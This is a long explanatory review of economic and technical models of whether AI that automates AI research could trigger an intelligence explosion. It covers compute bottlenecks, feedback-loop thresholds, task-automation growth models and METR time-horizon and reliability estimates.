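An elasticity below 1 stops the loop from accelerating forever, but the loop could have large effects first. At an elasticity of 0.8, research effort could rise as much as 16-fold, enough for years of progress in a few months if λ is close to 1. Fixed computing power would prevent even a temporary surge only if the elasticity were closer to 0.5.

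In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by greatly increasing compute per employee.

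When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, a lack of computing power would not stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of leading models. If researchers must test a new method in an experiment nearly as large as the latest model, the relevant quantity is the number of experiments of that size a company can afford. These experiments have become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

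The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, which is 27 times the assumed ratio. This error would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

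The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below the theoretical threshold. The difference may not matter much in practice, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 still allows research effort to rise more than 300-fold.

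The choice between the estimates depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. A one-off improvement of this kind would not remove the bottleneck permanently, but AI that kept getting better at designing small experiments might. More efficient training would not help by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for leading models in the same proportion.

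### How strong the loop is now

Chan and colleagues' example begins with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI already helps researchers enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software on AI capability > 1

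A software improvement makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces further software improvements. If those further improvements are larger than the original one, the loop amplifies itself. The return to research is the same ratio as r, except that its measure of research effort includes computing power as well as people.

They set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume research inputs have too. They base that assumption on staff numbers, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and computing power, which has grown about threefold.

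They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, multiplying training compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) is associated with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a 2.72-fold software improvement also adds about 6.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the next such improvement needs 2.72 times as much research effort, or about 15% more for each point. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

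The actual effect seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this fourfold gain over the 16 points and get about 9% per point.

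They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it would fall to about 8%, below the 9% average. That substitution is not quite fair, because their estimate leaves out computing power, but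 it shows that small differences in the estimates could change the conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. It suggests that, on average, the loop was not self-sustaining between early 2025 and mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because they expect each point's effect to keep rising.

Even if the loop became self-sustaining, it might not stay that way, because AI may be best at improving parts of the system that have little room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Progress would then speed up only briefly, until other parts of the system held it back.

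METR found signs of such limits when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first gains more cheaply, but made almost no further gains after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of what newer systems could do.

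The acceleration might also be limited to the skills that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though a narrow system might discover a learning method that helps with everything else.

### Serial work and delays

Ten thousand researchers can't finish a project 10,000 times as fast as one researcher if some steps have to wait for others. The growth equation only partly accounts for this, because it reduces the benefit of adding researchers but puts no upper limit on the speed of progress. With a λ of 0.5, progress is 10 times as fast with 100 times as many researchers, and 100 times as fast with 10,000 times as many.

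Philip Trammell, in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), argues that there may be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this limit adds another parameter to the conventional model, so comparing past software growth with past research effort isn't enough to predict an explosion. Suppose that a tenth of the work on each advance has to happen in sequence. Adding researchers can then make the advance happen at most ten times as fast. Historical data might never show this limit if the human workforce was too small to come near it.

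*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a model could include the limit by assuming that a growing AI workforce does the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later additions with work that is harder to divide. AI could still shorten a sequence of steps by thinking faster than people, but that helps less when the slow step is an experiment.

Training runs cause a similar problem. Chan and colleagues say a run can take three months or more, but in their 17-month example the ninth doubling takes only about 16 days. Progress could not keep up that pace if every improvement needed a new training run of today's length. Developers might keep improving a model they had already trained, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would help. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines in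 theory how the time between rounds of research could affect an intelligence explosion.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from such delays. His model compares how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how much harder that research has become. The ratio, R, works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, an extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, and if R is below 1, its effect dies away. When research is very fast, the growth rate of these extra gains approaches ln(R)/τ, where τ (tau) is the time an improvement takes to reach the next generation.

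If R is 1.4 and the delay is six months, for example, the extra gains can grow at most 1.4-fold every six months, or about twofold a year, even if the research takes almost no time. Cutting the delay to three months raises the limit to nearly fourfold a year. These numbers are illustrative, since Burtsev doesn't estimate R for real laboratories.

His model also suggests that the start of self-amplification would be hard to see. When R is only slightly above 1, the extra gains grow so slowly that they look like ordinary progress. A large increase in spending can also make progress fast while R is still below 1. Benchmark trends, whether steep or steady, are therefore poor evidence about whether the compounding view is right.

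The feedback loop can also span more than one company. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate based on a single company could miss the acceleration.

### Tasks that only people can do

Full automation of research may arrive late, because AI could remain unable to do some parts long after it has taken over the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

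Tadepalli's model applies this idea to AI research. It treats capability as the share of tasks that AI can do and efficiency as the amount of work AI does per unit of inference compute. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, then even unlimited artificial labour can raise research capacity only by a factor of

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, while automating 90% allows a 370-fold increase. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, automating 90% would allow only a tenfold increase, because the human researchers could do no more than move to the remaining tenth.

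In this model, an explosion requires capability to improve fast enough to keep the remaining human tasks from becoming a bottleneck, and efficiency to improve fast enough to supply more artificial labour from the same chips. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1, so very fast progress on one does not make up for slow progress on the other.

Tadepalli estimates capability growth using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and counts only that share, which gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold. The efficiency return is 1.07, barely above it.

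He then ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs within plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. He stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing what matters most. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

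The capability estimate is probably the more optimistic of the two. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and that METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, have the same spread of lengths as real research. Choosing a research direction or judging a surprising result may be hard for AI even when it takes a person only ten minutes. If AI improves at such tasks much more slowly than its time horizon grows, capability could become the tighter limit.

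Tadepalli's model also omits some possible accelerations. It never reaches full automation, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker. These omissions favour the gradual view, although leaving out compute for experiments favours the compounding view.

### The start of the loop and the deciding parameter

Erdil's objections to a software explosion correspond to different parts of these models. If artificial researchers would run short of computing power for experiments, as he expects, the elasticity of substitution is low. If software advances depend on scale, past estimates of r are too high. His claim that AI research is as hard to automate as other remote work concerns when the loop begins. Chan and colleagues' growth equation can't predict that date because it models only the period after full automation.

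That date may explain much of his disagreement with the compounding view. He gives a 10% chance to a temporary tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress within a decade, and about a 30% chance to the full automation of remote work in the same period. If the speed-up requires automated research, and research is automated at about the same time as other remote work, his figures imply about a one-in-three chance of the speed-up once automation happens. Someone who shared his view of the feedback loop but expected automated research by 2030 would have much shorter timelines.

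A tenfold acceleration would not immediately produce AI better than humans at everything. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings in 17 months make software about 500 times as good. Under the relationship between software and the ECI that Cunningham and colleagues assume, this improvement adds about 40 points to the ECI, or nearly three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The acceleration would have a larger effect afterwards, but only if progress could stay ten times as fast while the remaining problems became harder.

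Once AI does most AI research, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power matters most. If it is 0.5, millions of artificial researchers could at most double research effort, so even a high r would not produce an explosion. Progress would then depend largely on the supply of chips, as the gradual view predicts. If the elasticity is near or above 1, a shortage of computing power would limit research much less, and the outcome would depend on r, which most estimates put only slightly above 1. Tadepalli finds that the growth of efficiency matters most, but his model leaves out the shortage of experiments that could make the elasticity decisive.

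Whitfill and Wu's estimates of −0.10 and 2.58 cover almost the whole range of possibilities. Experiments inside AI companies could narrow that range by measuring how much more a team achieves when it gains artificial researchers but no computing power. If the team's output kept rising as the number of researchers grew a hundredfold, the compounding view would become much more plausible. If output levelled off after doubling, AI better than humans at everything could still be decades away, even with fully automated AI research.

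## Models of an economy automated task by task

Even if AI takes over AI research, people or machines still have to grow food, build power stations and look after patients. Another group of models therefore covers the whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and calculate how output changes as machines take over more of them.

Gradualists can cite the many models of this kind that predict modest growth for decades, though slow economic growth doesn't imply slow progress in AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will progress.

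### The arithmetic of bottleneck tasks

Suppose a firm's product requires ten equally long tasks, and the firm has one worker on each. Machines then take over five of the tasks, at no cost and unlimited speed. If the displaced workers can help with the other five, each of those tasks has two workers instead of one, and output doubles. Making the machines better at their five tasks can't raise output further, because people still have to do the other five.

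In general, if machines do a fraction a of the tasks and people move to the rest, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a). This limit is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold, as much as going from nothing to 90%.

How fast the economy grows depends on how quickly the share of tasks that are automated rises. If it goes from 50% to 90% over 20 years, output per person rises fivefold, or about 8% a year. The same change gives growth of 17% a year if it takes ten years, and 38% if it takes five. Bottlenecks limit output at each stage of automation but don't determine how long the stage lasts.

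The formula also fits past growth surprisingly well. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. For that fall in the human share, from 67% to 19%, the formula gives growth of about 1.7% a year. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. The match may be partly luck, since Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, and call this a "heroic measurement".

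Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. A restaurant with very cheap food can attract customers with fewer waiters, so food partly substitutes for service. The table shows how much the ceiling rises when tasks can more easily substitute for one another, using the formula from Tadepalli's model of research.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Machines do 50% | Machines do 90% | Machines do 99% |
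|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

All these upper limits assume that displaced workers can do the remaining work. A translator who loses their job can't immediately work as an electrician, so the gains could be much smaller at first.

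### Acemoglu's estimate

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two estimates from 2023, 1.5 extra percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years.

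He began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying this by an average cost saving of about 14% gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over the ten years.

Economists widely accept this kind of multiplication for small changes, so the dispute is about the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings come from early experiments with chatbots. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. If AI halved the cost of 40% of tasks, the gain would be 20%, or nearly 2% a year.

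Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 might do as it spreads. It is of little use for estimating when AI will surpass people, because its inputs are largely based on the assumption that AI won't improve greatly within the decade.

### Free software and free thinking

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that AI may become very capable but argues that "weak links" would still slow its effect on growth. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

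To measure the effect, suppose AI does some set of tasks without limit while the output of every other task stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, gives a figure of 19% for replacing all cognitive labour.

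The formula gives the same 19% gain if cognitive labour earns a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into physical jobs and did them equally well, the physical workforce would double, and the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48%. The 19% is therefore closer to the effect just after automation than to a long-run limit.

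None of these figures is a forecast of when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. Someone could expect this to happen in 2030 and still accept the 19% figure.

### When automation feeds on itself

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model to study how AI might affect growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, they found that bottlenecks could restrain growth even after extensive automation, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. They set the path of automation in advance and held constant the productivity of people and machines at each task.

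In Jones and Tonetti's model, the path of automation depends on technological progress. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have removed 87% of later productivity growth in private business. In the model, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of that output pays for research that improves the machines further.

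Two simulations of future growth both use an elasticity of 0.3. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the historical rate in private business. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth never accelerated. In the second, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, as it is in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

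The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, which is too high, at about twice the actual rate. But it may be too cautious about how fast machines improve. It assumes about 10% a year, while the cost of AI work at a fixed benchmark score has recently fallen nearly fivefold a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation to come earlier.

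Jones and Tonetti also assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so machines take over both at the same pace. Erdil would find this assumption natural, but it excludes the possibility most important to the compounding view, that AI automates its own research first. They set returns to research effort at a third, the estimate for the whole economy, whereas most estimates for AI software are around 1 or higher. The simulations therefore show how slowly growth accelerates if AI research is typical of the economy, but they don't test whether AI research is typical.

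### Growth that pays for more chips

Erdil agrees that growth will eventually explode, but he expects the explosion to come from the whole economy rather than from a single data centre. Broad automation would raise output, firms would invest the extra output in chip factories and power stations, and AI working throughout the economy would generate data that laboratories lack.

Such a loop is possible because machines can multiply in a way that workers can't. A company that doubles its machines today soon runs short of people to operate them. If machines did every task, including building more machines, doubling them would double output. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

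Even then, the acceleration could take time. Suppose firms invest 20% of output, the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. The stock of machines grows by 3% a year. If each machine also becomes 4% more productive every year, output grows by about 7%. After 17 years machines are twice as productive, so the same 20% buys more of them, and growth reaches about 15%. If firms invested half of output instead, growth would be about 19% from the start.

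Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which Erdil helped build, joins this loop to AI development. Spending on chips and better algorithms increases effective computing power, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. Automation increases output, and part of the output pays for more chips. The model's date for full automation depends heavily on how much computing power the user assumes it will take, so GATE is better at showing how investment and automation reinforce each other than at predicting dates. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met.

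Forethought thinks the slower, physical loops are more likely to sustain themselves than the software loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for chip production. Erdil could accept that ranking and still expect the physical loops to start only after broad automation.

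### How much automation is enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of feedback loop. AI workers can produce goods, and the income buys chips to run more AI workers. They can also improve software and chips, so each dollar buys more AI labour. Growth becomes explosive when these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

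For an economy without bottlenecks, a simplified form of their condition is

r₁h + r₂s + g + (r₃/ℓ)q > 1

Here h, s, g and q are the shares of workers' present tasks that AI takes over in hardware research, software research, the production of goods and services, and other research. The returns to research effort are r₁ for hardware, r₂ for software and r₃ for other research, and ℓ is labour's share of income. Each term measures how much more AI labour a 1% increase eventually produces through one loop. If the terms add up to more than 1, every increase leads to a larger one.

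Past research suggests returns of roughly 5 for chips (ignoring factory delays), 1 for software and a third for the wider economy. With labour earning 60% of income, the condition becomes

5h + s + g + 0.56q > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum passes 1 when that share reaches about 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues of their work, gives the same threshold. Hardware research counts for several times as much in the sum as ordinary production. Automating slightly more than a fifth of hardware research would be enough alone to pass 1, while automating all software research would only just bring the sum to 1.

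This explains why, in one of the paper's simulations, output becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. By the rough formula, software contributes 1 and the other sectors add 0.33, so the sum is clearly above the threshold of 1. Davidson and colleagues note that the explosion might take many decades if the sum were only slightly above 1.

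The threshold is low largely because the four economists assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker becomes less useful as output from the tasks that only people can do falls behind, so the terms in the sum shrink. They accept that bottlenecks matter but show that AI can overcome them if it keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

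Under the fixed-proportions formula, for output to grow by 20% a year, the share of tasks left to people must shrink by a sixth each year. At that rate, it would fall from 90% to 10% in about 12 years.

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | When AI takes over research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 0.3 | at the same pace as other work | growth of 2.5% in 2075 |
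| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 0.3 | at the same pace as other work | growth near 10% in 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues, six-year simulation | 1 | software research first | infinite output within six years |

The forecasts of decades assume strong bottlenecks, machines that improve at historical rates, and research that AI automates no earlier than other work. The six-year result assumes no bottlenecks and starts with software research already automated, so it doesn't estimate how long people will take to reach that starting point. The elasticity doesn't explain all of the difference in timing, since in the computer-industry simulation faster improvement in machines is enough to bring very rapid growth forward by generations.

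### Work that stays with people

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons.

To automate rewiring, engineers would have to build a robot that can work in cramped spaces where no two walls are alike and that costs less than an electrician. Regulation can preserve a job that a machine can do, for instance by requiring a licensed person to sign off the wiring. In sport, customers want a human performer, so a robot that always won at tennis would not replace the players, just as chess programs have not replaced grandmasters.

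Supporters of the compounding view reply that AI able to do all research would also design the robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in global research effort at less than 5% a year, and estimates that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. It predicts that this will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade once AI rivals human researchers, though with less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

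Robot design may fall in between, since developers can do much of it in simulation but must still build and test the machines. If a million capable robots existed and their number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach a billion. A better design would not remove that wait unless it also made robot factories much quicker to build. AI could therefore become better than electricians at their work well before it replaced most of them.

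Regulation and a taste for human service bear even less on capability. Parents who insist on a human teacher can keep teachers employed indefinitely, but they don't make AI any worse at teaching. They also don't slow the feedback loop that improves AI, because chip factories don't depend on teaching as directly as they depend on electricity. Models that combine all tasks into a single output don't capture this difference. The only bottlenecks that could delay AI better than humans at everything are in its own supply chain, such as construction work, power-station permits and the manufacture of chip-making equipment.

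### What wages, prices and the labour share could reveal

Spending on software can help test the elasticity. Suppose AI halves the price of software relative to other things. If the elasticity is 0.3, software's share of GDP should fall from 2% to about 1.2%, because people buy only a little more of it. At an elasticity of 1 the share should stay the same, and at 2 it should double. A falling share would support Jones. Growth in AI companies' revenue is a poor test, because AI is also taking over tasks that people used to do, which raises spending on it even if tasks are strong complements.

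Wages are harder to interpret. If human work is the bottleneck, pay should rise fastest in jobs that machines can't do, such as nursing and electrical work. But Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall even under full automation, because workers would receive a rapidly shrinking share of rapidly growing output. Rising wages would therefore suggest that people remain essential if the labour share also held steady, but not if it collapsed as output grew.

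The labour share also needs careful interpretation. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 without explosive growth. In their slower simulation, capital's share eventually rises to 100% if machines can do everything and falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need people. Yet growth follows almost the same path in both cases for 75 years, so an observer could not tell from national growth figures which outcome was coming.

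Data from individual industries would be more informative. If chip designers and AI laboratories spent a rapidly falling share of their research budgets on people while producing as many advances as before, that would suggest AI was automating research ahead of other work. The gradual view could still be right if the elasticity were low and chip supply grew slowly. It would be less plausible if robot prices also fell quickly and robots began to take over construction and factory work, because the physical bottlenecks would then be easing too.

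## Tests of what AI systems can do and how reliably

Testers look for evidence of when AI will be able to do most research, or most work of any kind, by giving AI systems work and checking the results. This is more direct than using growth models, which can't supply the date. AI now does so well on clearly specified software tasks that testers are running out of hard ones. It still does badly when the goal is unclear and nobody can check the result quickly.

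### Time horizons

AI systems usually master a test within a few years, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old scores. METR avoided this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this let METR combine three sets of tasks. The easiest take a programmer a few seconds, and the hardest include research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours.

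METR times people with relevant expertise on the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it also runs each AI model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. An AI system may finish a task that takes people four hours in minutes, but the task still counts as four hours long.

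Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added the value for Claude Mythos Preview later.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
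| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the estimates with more tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Wiblin uses a doubling time of about four months. In one year, a horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

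METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and its original tasks went no higher than 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say little about the model's upper limit, and the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Growth from o1's 40 minutes to 5 hours in 14 months would mean a doubling every 4.8 months, while growth to 66 hours would mean a doubling every 2.1 months. Even the slower rate is faster than the trend of doubling every seven months, though this comparison ignores the error in o1's score.

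Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, some of which are guesses because no tester completed the task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but all the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that error would move a forecast by only about five months. The trend would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

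Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in their horizons in those years took less improvement than growth since o1, which has been outside that range.

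These horizons are a less certain guide to other work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every METR task, none involves dealing with other agents, resources rarely run short, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few of them. *How to game the METR plot* adds that, when that critique was published, only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most, and most of these were in cybersecurity and machine learning, where AI companies were already training their models intensively. METR has since added many tasks, but rapid progress in the areas that companies care about most needn't mean equally rapid progress elsewhere.

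### How long high reliability would take

Few employers would replace a worker with a system that fails half the time. Gradualists often argue that making AI reliable enough could alone take decades. They cite the "march of nines" in self-driving, in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. METR's data can be used to roughly check the claim that reliability will take decades.

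In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord considers a simple model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. A system with a 16-hour horizon then completes half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of all 32-hour tasks. The longest task it can do at a success rate p is

task length = time horizon × log₂(1/p)

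For a 16-hour horizon, this gives about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the 99% figure must double about 9.5 times before AI can complete a month's work that reliably. That would take a little over three years if each doubling took four months, and 5.5 years if each took seven.

Ord's model seems slightly too generous. The measured 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours and 6 minutes, not the 5 hours his model implies. In the kind of curve METR fits, each halving of task length improves the odds of success by the same factor. Shortening the task from 16 hours, the 50% horizon, to 3.1 hours improves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. The task must be about 230 times shorter than 16 hours, or roughly 4 minutes, for the odds to reach 99:1. Reaching 99% reliability on a task of a given length would therefore take fewer than two more doublings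 of the horizon than Ord's model implies.

The starting point is much lower for work inside AI companies. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve of METR's kind with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours fits all three OpenAI figures, and it gives 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds.

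| Starting point | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings to a working month at 99% | Time if each takes 4 months | Time if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Ord's model | 16 hours | 5 hours | 14 minutes | 9.5 | 3.2 years | 5.5 years |
| METR's tasks, curve fitted to the measured 80% horizon | 16 hours | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 11.2 | 3.7 years | 6.5 years |
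| OpenAI's research tasks, fitted curve | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 7 seconds | 16.3 | 5.4 years | 9.5 years |

The 99% figures are extrapolations, and the seven seconds shouldn't be taken literally. But the table shows how far progress would have to slow before reliability alone took decades. The process would take 20 years if each doubling took about 25 months from the first starting point, or 15 months from the last.

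The calculation assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, which may not continue once growth in computing power slows. It also assumes that 99% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons. Witkin notes that METR's 80% horizons have improved at a similar rate to its 50% ones, but no such record exists for 99%. Jobs in which a failure could kill someone need reliability above 99%, and under Ord's model each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster pace. But few people successfully finish 99% of their month-long projects, so AI could match human reliability in many jobs well before it reached 99% on projects of that length.

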